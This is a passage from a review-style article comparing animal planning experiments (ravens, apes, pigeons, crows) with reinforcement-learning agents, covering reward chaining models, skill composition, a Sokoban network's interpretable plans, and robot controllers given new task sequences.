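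Lind assumed that the animals already had everyday skills such as holding objects and moving between rooms. The simulated animals then received roughly the published training. The apes had at least 11 trials with the tube and five with the hook, and the ravens had at least eight with the stone and 35 with the bottle cap. Lind also gave the ravens five unrewarded experiences with the useless objects, guessing the number because the ravens' experimenters had not reported it. All objects started out equally attractive. The main reward was worth 6 and the snack 2, with α set to 0.2 and β to 1. Each simulation included 500 animals.

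| Test | Real animals | Simulated animals |
|---|---|---|
| Apes, tube | Improved from the first experiment to the second | Same trend |
| Apes, hook | Did worse than with the tube | Same trend |
| Apes, hook carried back but not used | Brought the right tool 2 times in 16 | Brought it more often |
| Ravens, stone | High, then lower with the snack on offer, then almost perfect | Same pattern, but fewer correct choices |
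| Ravens, bottle cap | Almost always right, with a dip when the snack first appeared | Close match, with a smaller dip |

The simulated apes also did worse than the simulated ravens, as the real apes did. They had received less training with the tools and had no chance to learn that the other objects were useless.

Conditioned reinforcement explains why a simulated raven passes up the snack. Training raises the value of taking the stone to nearly 6, while taking the snack is worth 2. With β at 1, the decision rule makes the raven about 55 times (exp(4)) as likely to choose the stone as the snack. When Lind removed *w* from the model, the simulated animals no longer learned to choose the useful object, and the ravens took the snack more and more often.

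The delays hardly matter in the simulation because *v* and *w* are long-term memories. The raven only has to find the stone as attractive as it did in training, and later remember what to do with a stone in front of the apparatus, so it does not have to keep a plan in mind for 17 hours.

The simulated ravens matched the real ones well with the bottle cap, on which the real birds had 35 training trials, but did worse than them with the stone, on which the birds had at least eight. If the real ravens were planning, a model based on accumulated reward should fall short most where there was least training, as it did here. Lind attributes the shortfall to the ravens' long experience with people, objects and experiments, which is plausible but untested. Lind also compared the simulations with the animals' average scores at the end of each phase, after they had been earning rewards in the tests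 themselves, so their first choices would be more revealing.

The apes' hook test without tool use is hard to interpret as evidence for or against simple reward learning. Mulcahy and Call designed it to rule out that explanation by giving apes that came back with the hook a reward they did not need the tool to get. They argued that if the apes did worse here than when they could use the tool, reward learning alone was not driving their choices. Lind replies that the connection between hook and reward was less clear in this test, and that a larger penalty for carrying the hook would bring the simulation closer to the result, though this second suggestion means adjusting the model after the fact.

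### Whether this counts as planning

Critics had already proposed simpler explanations for the ravens' choices before Lind's simulations appeared. Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) maintained in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* that the ravens were planning. Lind quotes their definition of flexible planning as deciding about a future the animal cannot currently perceive, in an area where it has no inborn tendency to act that way. The simulated ravens meet this definition. They choose a stone because of an apparatus that is out of sight, and nothing in the program predisposes them to collect stones.

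A defender of the raven study could accept that chaining is a form of planning, but would then have to give up the claim that ravens have a special ability. Alternatively, they could tighten the definition of planning to require that the animal imagine the future event. Lind states that the model cannot do this, as it cannot simulate outcomes, travel mentally in time or reorganise what it knows. But the model makes much the same choices as the ravens, so the study does not prove that ravens plan in this stricter sense.

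The dispute continued when Osvath and Kabadayi (2019), in *A theory stuck in evolutionary and historical time*, objected that proponents of a theory of two separate systems for thinking about time had misdescribed the raven results. Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, judged that the raven study does not demonstrate planning and called for experiments that test alternative explanations directly. Lind advises withholding reward during tests, so that the animal's behavior reflects only what it learned before.

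### Learning a sequence without remembering its order

A multi-step plan is of little use to an animal that cannot keep the steps in order, and Lind and Jon-And doubt that animals represent order well. They cite an analysis of more than 100 experiments in which animals had to distinguish sequences of sights or sounds. The results fit a *trace memory*, in which each stimulus leaves a trace that fades within seconds or minutes. The animal can tell which trace is stronger, but it does not store the stimuli as an ordered list.

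They argue that exact memory for order would greatly increase the number of situations an animal has to learn about. In a world of *n* stimuli, there are *n* situations for an animal that attends only to the current stimulus, and *n* to the power *d* for one that attends to the last *d* stimuli in order. With 20 stimuli, attending to the last three instead of only the current one raises the number from 20 to 8,000.

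Chaining avoids this problem because the current scene is the only cue for each step. A monkey with a key in its hand does not need to remember having opened a drawer. The crows remembered what lay behind each side of a screen, but that required memory of where things were, not of the order in which they appeared.

Lind and Jon-And apply the idea to a 2022 study in which two crows pecked bracket symbols on a touchscreen. The crows learned to peck in the nested order ABba, where A and a are an opening bracket and its partner, and B and b are another pair. A sentence with a clause inside it has the same structure. When shown pairs in combinations they had not been trained on, the crows produced the nested order more often than the alternatives ABab and AaBb. The experimenters concluded that crows can embed one structure in another, an ability that some linguists think only humans have.

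Rey and Fagot noticed that the closing symbols always had a border, and proposed an explanation that doesn't require the crows to understand nesting. The crows could learn not to begin with a bordered symbol, so they would start with the two opening ones, say A and then B. In training, b had come directly after B, so they would peck b next. They had also learned not to peck the same symbol twice, which left only a. These three habits produce the correct answer on a combination held out of training. Lind and Jon-And's account does not test this explanation against the crows' behaviour with unbordered symbols, but that would be an easy way to check it.

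### An artificial pigeon with a box and a banana

The chaining model used a short list of labelled states. Such a list cannot represent the problem Epstein's pigeons faced, in which the box could be anywhere and the birds had to treat a banana as they had treated a green spot. Colin and Belpaeme (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Insight in the Artificial Pigeon*, gave this problem to an agent with neural networks, which can respond to pictures they have never seen.

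The agent sees the chamber from above as a ten-by-ten grid. The pigeon is a white block of three by three squares, the box is an orange block of two by two, the spot is one green square, and the banana is one yellow square. The agent can walk or peck in four directions, and jump on or off the box. A peck moves the box roughly away from the pigeon, with some randomness, so steering it takes skill. Success earns a reward of 10.

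Two networks learn together. The *critic* estimates how much reward to expect from the current picture, and the *actor* chooses an action. After each step, the critic compares its estimate with the reward received plus 0.9 times its estimate for the next picture. If that sum is higher than the original estimate, the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action. This is close to the chaining model, with the critic's estimate in place of *w*.

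Training resembled Epstein's, with separate tasks for pushing the box to the spot, pecking the banana from a fixed box, and unlearning aimless pushing. Colin and Belpaeme mixed these tasks and trained 20 agents until they succeeded within 50 steps on 90 percent of attempts. They trained another 20 for 150,000 steps beyond that point, and gave a third group of 20 none of this training. All 60 agents then faced the box and the banana in random places and continued learning from reward.

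Few of the agents solved the problem on the first try, so Colin and Belpaeme report how fast the agents learned it over repeated attempts. Colin's doctoral thesis, *Intentions and Creative Insights* (2020), gives the average numbers of steps and adds agents of a different design.

| Agents | Steps of separate training | Steps on the test to reach 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 337,000 |
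| Trained to 90% success | 68,000 | 7,000 |
| Trained for 150,000 steps more | about 217,000 | 39,000 |
| One network per skill | 67,000 | 150,000 |
| One network per skill, with a penalty for switching | 67,000 | 124,000 |

Even with the steps of separate training included, the agents in the second row needed less than a quarter of the experience of those that started from nothing. But 7,000 steps is at least 140 attempts of 50 steps, and the total experience may have been several times larger because each learner ran 16 copies of the task in parallel. Three of Epstein's four fully trained pigeons needed one attempt of less than two minutes. The comparison is not exact, because the pigeons had to succeed only once while the agents had to succeed reliably, and because real pigeons come to the laboratory already knowing a good deal about the world.

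The agents with extra training had more varied results. Many failed for a long time and then improved rapidly, and the critic's estimate rose with their success. Colin and Belpaeme compare this pattern to the impasse before a human insight, and the rising estimate to people's ratings of how close they feel to a solution. In people, too much experience with one method can also make it harder to find another.

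On closer inspection, the agent's improvement looks less like insight. Colin looked for a single large surprise in the critic's signals and found many small ones that added up. The improvement looks sudden only when compared with the slow progress of untrained agents. The agent also improved rapidly while it was acting and collecting rewards, whereas a person with an insight usually has the solution before trying it.

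Colin and Belpaeme suggest that the agent has to learn to treat the yellow banana as it treated the green spot, and that the rest of the solution then follows. They did not examine the networks' internals to check this. Training both skills with a target of the same colour would help test it. If the agents then solved the problem at once, the obstacle was the change of target, but if they still needed thousands of steps, it was combining the skills.

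### One network for each skill

The 2019 agents used a single actor network for everything. Colin, Belpaeme and colleagues had argued in *Hierarchical reinforcement learning as creative problem solving* (2016) that an agent with separate skills and a controller to switch between them would behave more like a person having an insight, because one decision by the controller could change the agent's whole approach. Colin built such an agent for the thesis, with one network for pushing and another for climbing and pecking.

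It did far worse than the single network, as the table above shows, though better than agents with no training. Because each skill was trained separately, the agent had no chance to learn when to switch from one to the other. The controller had to learn this from scratch during the test. The sudden change of task could also have erased what the skill networks had learned, so Colin froze them for the first 40,000 steps. While frozen, the pushing network could not adapt from the spot to the banana. Performance jumped as soon as the networks could learn again.

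Colin also tried a simpler rule, in which each skill had its own critic and the skill whose critic predicted more reward took control. This rule is close to Epstein's idea of behaviours competing until the stronger one wins, but it proved unstable. Colin tested particular designs with particular settings, and says the results do not rule out hierarchical agents as a model of insight. The thesis then proposes another architecture, in which an agent predicts its own future decisions and uses the prediction to stay on course.

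### People who keep exploring

*Reinforcement Learning, not Supervised Learning, Can Lead to Insight* (Nonami, Fukuda and colleagues, 2018) examines the connection between learning and insight in people. In the experiment, 45 students chose 30 times between a red option, which paid off 70 percent of the time, and a green option, which paid off 40 percent of the time. The researchers then fitted two models to each student's choices. In the reinforcement model, the student adjusted the value of an option after every outcome. In the "supervised" model, the student chose at random for a while, estimated which option was better, and stopped learning. The reinforcement model fitted 23 students better, and the supervised model fitted the other 22 better.

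The same students had 30 seconds for each of 12 matchstick puzzles, in which moving one stick makes a false sum true. Three required an unusual idea, turning the plus sign into a second equals sign so that the line reads III = III = III. The reinforcement learners solved more of these three than the supervised learners (p = 0.011), and the groups did about equally well on the other nine.

The title claims more than this can support. Nonami and colleagues compared two groups of people without assigning them to a way of learning, and both models fitted some students almost equally well. They also report no difference between the groups in the choice task, with p = 0.248, but the test statistic they give, 1.711 with 43 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. The groups may therefore have differed in general ability or effort. Their own interpretation is narrower and more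 reasonable, that people who keep exploring after finding a good option may be more willing to try an odd one.

### What the simulated animals cannot work out

The chaining model and the artificial pigeon can both learn something new without food, since the sight of a key is enough if keys already have value. But both must go through a step and experience what follows before the step's stored value changes, whatever else the animal has found out.

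After long training, every state on the way to the peanuts is worth 10 to the monkey. If it then eats peanuts until they are worth nothing to it, it will still open the shut drawer 94 percent of the time when it sees it. The loss of value spreads back through the sequence as slowly as the original gain did. If the monkey completes the sequence, the value of "key in hand" drops from 10 to 5. On the second attempt, "key in sight" drops to 7.5, and the value of the shut drawer begins to fall only on the third.

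Real animals sometimes adjust to a change in a food's value sooner than the chaining model does. In the model, mice that had filled up on one flavour of liquid food would press as much for it as for another, because neither stored value would have changed yet. The real mice pressed less for the flavour they had filled up on. The model also fits Rescorla's animals only in part. It explains why they went on responding to the tone, two steps from the food, but not why they stopped responding to the visual cue that came just before the food. Lind acknowledges that the model does not yet have motivational states such as hunger, and suggests that researchers could add them as internal stimuli. However, a general drop in hunger would not explain the mice's behaviour, since they had eaten their fill in both conditions.

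The monkey would also learn nothing useful from finding the box of peanuts unlocked on the way in. It could skip the drawer and the key, but it would value the shut drawer as much as before until it had repeated the old routine or found that going straight to the box worked better.

To do better, an agent has to store which state follows each behaviour, as well as how good that behaviour has turned out to be. Engineers call this *model-based* reinforcement learning. Colin and Belpaeme list it among the possible remedies for their slow pigeons, since it would let trial and error happen in the agent's own simulation. A monkey that learned this way could find out, before touching the drawer, that it was no longer worth opening. It might still have to consider 1,000 sequences, but it could do so without moving.

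## Game and maze agents facing goals they were not trained on

A simulated monkey that has learned how good each action is for getting peanuts has not learned how to get a banana from the next room. To prepare an agent for a new goal, engineers can calculate the value of each action for that goal from the values the agent learned for old ones. They can also train it on a record of past journeys, so that it learns to reach every place in the record, or on so many puzzles that it learns to solve new ones. In the first method a formula combines what the agent has learned, in the second the combining happens during training, and in the third the agent does it while it acts.

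### Values for one goal or another

A *value function* gives, for each action in each situation, the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. An agent with a good value function doesn't need to plan ahead, because it can just take the action with the highest value.

Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, combined value functions in a simple video game. The agent moves one square at a time around a walled grid that holds six objects, a square and a circle in each of blue, beige and purple. Each step costs 0.1, and collecting the right object earns 1 and ends the game. The researchers trained one network to collect purple objects and another to collect blue ones. To get an agent that would collect either, they did no further training. They took the higher of the two networks' values for each action:

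Q(purple or blue) = max[Q(purple), Q(blue)]

Q denotes the value of an action. In a row of seven squares, a purple object is in square 1, a blue one is in square 7 and the agent is in square 3. An object *n* steps away is worth 1 − 0.1*n*.

| Move from square 3 | Value for purple | Value for blue | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 (2 steps in all) | 0.4 (6 steps) | 0.8 |
| Right | 0.6 (4 steps) | 0.6 (4 steps) | 0.6 |

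The agent goes left, to the purple object. The formula is exact because the game ends at one object or the other, so the best trip to either is the better of the two best trips. In the real game, the combined agent took the shortest path to the nearest blue or purple object.

The proof assumes that all the tasks share the same situations, actions and end points, and differ only in how much reward each end point gives. It also assumes that the stored values are the best possible ones, which a trained network only approximates, and that an action taken in a given situation has the same result every time. Suppose instead that a lift goes at random to a floor with a purple object or a floor with a blue one, and the game ends there. Ignoring step costs, taking the lift is worth 0.5 for purple and 0.5 for blue, so the formula gives it a value of 0.5 for an agent that accepts either object, when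 its true value is 1.

Van Niekerk and colleagues derived the formula from a more general one, for a kind of RL that penalises the agent for straying too far from a reference policy, such as choosing at random:

Q = τ · log[*w*₁·exp(Q₁/τ) + *w*₂·exp(Q₂/τ)]

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1 and set how much each goal matters. The temperature τ sets how strong the penalty is. If the two values are 0.8 and 0.4 and the weights are equal, the result is 0.62 at τ = 1, 0.73 at τ = 0.1 and 0.79 at τ = 0.01. As τ approaches zero, the weights stop mattering and the result approaches the larger of the two values.

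Collecting an object that is both blue and square is harder. Earlier work by Haarnoja and colleagues had shown that averaging the "blue" and "square" values gives an approximate answer. Suppose a beige square is at the left end of the row and a blue square is at the right, with the agent again in square 3. The "blue" values are 0.4 for left and 0.6 for right, and the "square" values are 0.8 and 0.6. Both moves average 0.6, so the agent has no reason to prefer moving right, toward the blue square. In the game, the agent using averaged values did reasonably well but behaved suboptimally near beige squares.

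### Why a combined value does not order steps

The game ends when the combined agent reaches any object, so its values don't account for what to do next. Van Niekerk and colleagues also let the game continue after each object, using combined values for blue, beige and purple. The agent collected everything, but it always went for whatever was most valuable at that moment, which can be inefficient. If one object lies one square to the right, another two squares to the left and a third five squares to the right, always going to the nearest takes 11 steps, while starting with the one on the left takes 9.

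Acting greedily fails when one step has to come before another. An agent that combines "reach the key" with "reach the box" will go to whichever is nearer, even if the box is locked. The chaining model handles this better because the key's value in that model comes from leading to the box.

*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to sequences. It first made "and" and "not" exact by storing a separate value for each end point the agent might aim for, with a penalty for stopping anywhere else. The value of "A and B" is then the lower of the values for A and B instead of their average.

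The order comes from a description of the task in a logical notation, such as "go to a button, then to a cylinder, and never enter a blue region". Software turns this into a small diagram of stages. Until the agent reaches a button, it uses the combined skill "button and not blue region". It then moves to the next stage and switches to "cylinder and not blue region". A standard algorithm chooses which stage to aim for next by calculating backwards from the end of the diagram. The researchers built this planning into the system, and it works on a diagram that a person has in effect supplied.

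In a simulated office, an agent spent 100,000 steps learning 11 simple skills. It then performed close to the best possible on four tasks without further training. The hardest was to deliver mail until none was left, then deliver coffee while people were in the office, then patrol four rooms, all without breaking any decorations. An agent trained directly on this task with a standard reinforcement learning method failed completely after 400,000 steps.

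In a version of the coloured-objects game, the combined policies were also close to optimal on average, but they sometimes failed on the tasks with the hardest constraints. Nangue Tasse and colleagues attribute this to small errors in the separate skills that build up over a sequence. The guarantee that an agent will finish its task also depends on the agent always being able to reach each stage's goal from wherever it is. Even when it finishes, it may take a longer route than necessary because it optimises each stage separately. For example, it may go to the nearest button when a slightly farther one is beside a cylinder it has to reach afterwards.

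### A trained layer that combines skills

A formula can combine skills only if they come as values it can use. In *Learning to Compose Skills*, Sahni, Tejani and colleagues (2017) instead trained a network layer to combine skills. Their agent moves around a maze where it has to collect or evade red, green and blue objects. Each of the six skills has its own network, which sums up the situation in a list of numbers. The researchers froze these networks and trained the new layer to merge two lists into one for the combined task.

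They then tested the layer on combinations it had not trained on. For example, before testing it on "collect blue while evading green", they trained it on the other five tasks of the same form. The held-out combinations were only mildly new, because the layer had practised the same way of combining on other colours.

| Held-out task | Average reward on first use |
|---|---|
| Collect red or blue | 0.79 |
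| Collect red, then green | 0.53 |
| Collect red or green while evading blue | 0.49 |
| Collect blue while evading green | 0.45 |
| Collect red while evading green and blue | 0.01 |

The last of these averaged close to zero because the agent succeeded only about half the time. The layer was applied twice in the tasks with three objects, although it had been trained only on pairs.

"Collect red, then green" is the only ordered task in the table, and chaining could produce it. A collected object disappears from the maze, so the agent can choose its next step from the picture by going to red if it is there and to green otherwise. The layer still had to learn this rule from other colours and apply it to a new pair, which no single skill could do.

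### Joining recorded journeys

Nobody has to supply the order of steps if the agent can find it in its records. Suppose a delivery robot has logged these journeys through a building:

- lobby, hall, library
- workshop, hall, office
- lobby, stairs, roof

Someone then asks it to go from the lobby to the office, which no single journey did. Engineers call this problem *trajectory stitching*.

A robot that learns by copying repeats what the recorded robot did in the same place with the same goal. If its goal is the office and it is in the lobby, it has no example to copy, because the two recorded trips through the lobby were going to the hall and the stairs. It has to guess. If it happens to reach the hall, it can copy the recorded trip from the workshop, which went through the hall to the office.

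Value learning can solve the problem before the robot moves. Let reaching the goal be worth 1, and let each extra step multiply the value by 0.9. For each recorded step, in which action *a* led from place *s* to place *s′*, the program updates its value for every possible goal *g*:

Q(*s*, *a*, *g*) ← 1 if *s′* is the goal, and otherwise 0.9 × max Q(*s′*, *a′*, *g*)

The maximum runs over the actions *a′* recorded at *s′*. With the office as the goal, going from the hall to the office is worth 1, so going from the lobby to the hall is worth 0.9. No action recorded on the stairs leads to the office, so the stairs are worth 0 and the robot goes to the hall. Taking the maximum joins the journeys, because the best action in the hall can come from a different journey than the one that led there.

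Value moves back from the goal here much as it does in the chaining model. The monkey in that model had to repeat the whole sequence before value moved back another step, but the program can replay its log any number of times. The program also keeps separate values for each goal, so a change of goal takes effect at once. A robot sent to the library instead of the office uses the values for the library, whereas the monkey goes on opening the drawer when it no longer wants peanuts.

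The robot would not cope as well with a change in the building. If someone locked the door between the hall and the office, the value of going to the hall would stay at 0.9 until the robot had recorded the locked door and updated its values. The joining took place in training. When the robot leaves the lobby, it chooses the hall because of its value, without representing the office door or anything else that comes later, so it is not planning by the definition used for the animals.

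Stitching needs journeys that overlap. The hall has the same name each time it appears in the robot's log, but a camera never records exactly the same picture twice, so a network has to learn that two different views show the same place. Robots that join skills end to end face a similar problem. A network can also assign a high value to an action that nobody recorded, and an agent learning only from a log cannot find out that the value is wrong. This is why the maximum above covers only recorded actions.

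Long journeys are also hard because the network has to estimate values accurately enough to detect very small differences. If each step multiplies the value by 0.99, a goal 500 steps away is worth about 0.0066, and a step in the right direction raises this by less than 0.0001.

*Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) reports that random wandering can teach an agent representations that support goal-directed behaviour, without the usual training that gradually improves a policy. The agents learn within one environment at a time, and planning in places they have never seen remains an open problem. The researchers designed the planning rules, so the agents learned only the representations from experience.

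### A network that solves box puzzles

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled space. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. An agent that goes for the nearest reward will often get stuck. The guarantee behind skill machines does not hold in Sokoban, because a bad push can put some goals permanently out of reach.

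Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban well without a built-in planner or model of the game. Its design comes from Arthur Guez and colleagues (2019). The network has three layers of memory, each laid out like the eight-by-eight board with 32 numbers for every square, and it updates all three layers three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained it by RL for 250 million moves on puzzles with four boxes and four targets, after which it solved 97.3 percent of unseen puzzles.

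This success alone does not show planning, since a large network might instead have learned many rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

They looked for the plans by training a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict two things about each square from the network's memory: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The training data were recordings of the memory during 3,000 games, labelled with what happened later in each game. The probe for a square saw only the 32 numbers stored for that square and could do little more than add them up with different weights, so it had almost no capacity to work out a route on its own.

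In one set of results, probes reading the network's last layer scored between 0.80 and 0.84 out of 1 on each of the four directions. Similar probes given only the contents of the board square scored zero because they nearly always predicted "never". The last-layer probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The arrows also showed the network's plans changing. In one puzzle, the network at first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have blocked the way to another box. A few updates later, it had switched to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other puzzles, it planned to push two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route in the middle of a game, the network found another route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, its plan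 sometimes did not change to use it. The researchers made these puzzles to show such changes clearly, so the examples do not show how often the network corrects its plans.

### Changing the plan

Information in a network's memory may not affect what the network does, so Bush and colleagues changed the memory and watched the agent's behaviour. They built 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to its target. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction to the first square of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route.

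| Layer changed | Agent walks the long route | Same, with random patterns | Box goes the long route | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The probe's patterns did much better than the random ones, which sometimes worked but varied widely in their success. Writing "never" on the short route is a little like building a wall there, and an agent with no plan might also go round a wall. Without the "never" patterns, the interventions' success dropped a lot for the agent's own route and much less for the box's. This suggests that the agent chooses box routes more by following the directions in its memory than by avoiding squares.

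Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on a similar network, trying to change single moves in difficult standard puzzles instead of specially made ones. Changing the stored direction of a box changed the agent's move accordingly 49 percent of the time. That figure includes attempts to make the agent push a box where it would get stuck, which tended to fail. When they counted a success if any of the three other directions worked without getting a box stuck, the figure was 82.5 percent. The corresponding figures for the agent's own movements were only 7 and 21 percent. The network seems to plan mainly where the boxes will go and to fit the agent's steps around that.

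A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), did not need probes. The researchers inspected all 96 sets of numbers in the network's memory and found that 59 directly record parts of a route. When they wiped what those 59 had carried over from the previous update, the share of puzzles solved fell by 58 percentage points, compared with 10 points when they wiped the other 37. To check that the difference was not just due to the number wiped, they also wiped a random 37 of the 59, and the share fell by 41 points.

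The researchers also traced how the network builds a route. It marks a few squares next to each box and each target, then extends these marks a little with every update, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. Where two routes leave a box in different directions, each weakens the other until only the stronger one is left. When the researchers cut the connections through which routes weaken each other, in a puzzle with two equally good routes, both stayed active.

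### Time to think

Because routes grow by a few squares per update, the network should do better if it has more updates before it must move. Bush and colleagues built puzzles in which the agent starts next to a box with a target just beyond it. Pushing the box onto the target earns an immediate reward but blocks a corridor that leads to another box, so the agent has to push the first box out of the way instead. With the shortest corridor, the agent solved at least half of the puzzles without extra time. To do as well with longer corridors, it needed to stand still for one, two and then three turns, with three needed for a corridor of 14 squares. During the wait, the probes showed a route growing back from the far end of the corridor, and the plan for the first box changed when the route reached the entrance.

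On ordinary puzzles of medium difficulty, the network in the 2024 study solved 4.7 percentage points more when it had to wait six turns before moving, and the gain was larger on harder puzzles. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the network had learned to take extra time on its own. Early in a puzzle, it sometimes walked in a circle back to the same square without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Its plans improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments in other games, by 0.96 points a turn against 0.60. Forcing it to wait six turns at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with an option to stand still for a small penalty, it often stood still instead of circling.

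This is much better evidence about pauses than the animal studies could provide, because the researchers could impose a pause, show that it improved the result, and see what changed in the network's memory during it.

### Whether the network is planning

In the corridor puzzles, chaining would predict that the agent pushes the first box onto the nearby target, because that situation has led to reward many times and nothing in view on that square shows that the push is a mistake. The network without extra time makes this push in the longer corridors. With extra time, it acts on a representation of its future steps and the target they lead to, which fits the definition of planning used for the animals. It would be hard to make this case from behaviour alone, as the arguments over the crows showed.

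Researchers still disagree about how much the network does beyond that. The 2024 study distinguished having a plan from *search*, which means producing several plans, estimating how good each is and picking the best. Taufeeque and colleagues found no number in the network that represented the value of a plan, and concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search. The 2025 study weakens that conclusion, because competing routes exist side by side and the network selects between them. But it does not seem to compare their lengths. It prefers short routes because they join up first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. The network compares routes more crudely than a search program would, though by the same definition it can still be planning.

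The network's design also suits this game unusually well. Its memory has the same layout as the board, and it applies the same operation to every square, so a route can spread from one square to the next. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a network of a different type and, more tentatively, in a version of Pac-Man. They left open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

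The layout also let the network solve some puzzles larger than those it was trained on. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its output stage, which works only for boards of the original size, and tested it on larger puzzles. It solved 64 of 484 puzzles that exceeded ten squares in both directions, compared with 221 of 486 that fitted the original size. On simple zigzag paths, it solved boards up to 15 squares wide but failed from 16, however long it waited. When the 2025 study made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40-by-40 level.

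Unlike Epstein's pigeons, which learned their skills separately, the Sokoban network practised whole puzzles from the start, with 900,000 of them in its training set. Its results show that reward alone can produce a planner, but not that a network trained separately to push single boxes and to walk through mazes would combine the two skills on its first full puzzle.

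## Robots and web agents given new sequences of familiar tasks

Much of the engineering work on combining robot skills concerns the transition from one skill to the next. A Sokoban player finishes each push on an exact square, but a robot arm that has just opened a drawer could have stopped in any of countless positions, and its next skill has to start from there.

### Where one skill ends and the next begins

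Robotics researchers usually describe a skill by the situations in which it can start, the policy it follows, and a rule for when it stops. Richard Sutton and colleagues set out this description in 1999 and called such a skill an *option*. According to *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), an option's policy can come from reinforcement learning, copying demonstrations or a hand-written controller.

Suppose a robot's drawer-opening skill counts as successful when the drawer is at least 10 centimetres open, and successful attempts leave it anywhere from 10 to 20 centimetres open, with every distance equally likely. The robot learned to pick up a key only from drawers open 15 centimetres or more, and in a narrower gap its gripper catches on the drawer front. Each skill works 95 percent of the time in its own tests, but when the robot uses one after the other, it gets the key only about 45 percent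 of the time, because half of the successful openings are too narrow. If they were all wide enough, it would get the key about 90 percent of the time.

This failure occurs because training with the key did not cover the situations that the opening skill produces. A planning program that records only whether the drawer is open or shut would not detect it.

Engineers can fix a failed transition between two skills by changing either one. In *skill chaining*, which George Konidaris and Andrew Barto introduced in 2009, each new skill learns to finish where the next one can start. The robot in the example would practise opening the drawer until the gap was always at least 15 centimetres. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of such methods, compares skills to funnels. Each skill can start from a wide range of situations and ends in a narrow range, and a sequence works if the narrow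 end of each funnel fits inside the wide end of the next. Skill chaining starts with the last skill and works backwards, as some animal trainers do when they teach a sequence.

*Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) reviews later fixes for this problem. One group trained each new skill from wherever the previous one stopped, which here would mean practising with narrow gaps. Another trained a short policy to connect the two skills, which could pull the drawer a little farther. These methods adjust one skill with knowledge of the other, so the skills no longer count as separately trained.

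### A bookmark, then a pen

Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, tested three controllers for a simulated two-armed robot on a new instruction to put a bookmark and then a pen onto the same open book. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model with no robot-specific training, used camera images and readings of the robot's position to send commands for where to move the grippers. The other two controllers, π0.5 and OpenWAM-α, are neural networks trained on 6,600 demonstrations of the 26 tasks in EBench, a set of simulated household, shop and factory jobs.

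| Controller | Attempts with both objects placed in order | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 of 10 | 1.00 |
| π0.5 | 0 of 10 | 0.40 |
| OpenWAM-α | 0 of 10 | 0.35 |

An attempt earned half a point if the robot placed the bookmark first, so, judging from the averages, π0.5 did this eight times and OpenWAM-α seven times. Both policies either placed the bookmark and stopped, or went straight for the pen. They may have learned to stop there from the demonstrations, if those ended once the bookmark was on a book.

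This pilot's results could reflect either a missing skill or a failure to combine skills the policies already had. Their training included placing a bookmark on a book, and placing a pen in a holder or on a ruler, but never a pen on a book. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore covers more than ordering, and they do not report trying the policies on the pen and the book alone. On the benchmark's standard pen task, π0.5 failed all 20 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 3 of 20, so that task is probably much harder than laying a pen on an open book.

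GPT-6 Astra's success did not require much planning either, because the instruction named both steps and gave their order. Epstein's pigeons had to find the order themselves.

Controlling the robot directly, the model succeeded on 73 percent of attempts at EBench's short tasks and 27 percent at the long ones. Many of the failures were physical. In a task with several detergent bottles, a bottle tipped over or fell in 19 of 20 attempts, and the model then spent its remaining time picking bottles up. In other failures, the model left out a step. In seven of 20 attempts at loading a dishwasher, it declared the job finished with the door still open. The instruction asked only for the bowls to go in, but the demonstration the model had received ended with the door shut.

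Yao and colleagues also let the model hand control to a trained policy for short periods. With a policy called InternW0-Δ, the overall success rate was 56 percent, compared with 47 percent for the model alone and 49 percent for the policy alone. But the handovers also caused new failures. In 49 attempts, the combination failed where the model alone had succeeded, and in 30 of these an object was lost or misplaced while the policy had control or just after the model took it back. On a shopping task, the policy succeeded 60 percent of the time alone and 5 percent when combined with the model.

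### Familiar scenes bring back familiar tasks

π0.5 is a *vision-language-action model*, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, studied what such models do when a new instruction pairs two skills they have already learned. They took four models trained on a set of simulated kitchen tasks, including six in which the robot picks something up and puts it somewhere. The models succeeded on 89 to 97 percent of attempts at those six tasks. On five new pairings of the same objects and places, they succeeded on 2 to 51 percent.

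π0.5 had learned to pick up a wine bottle and to put an object on the stove. When told to put the wine bottle on the stove, it picked up the bottle but put it on the rack, as it had in training.

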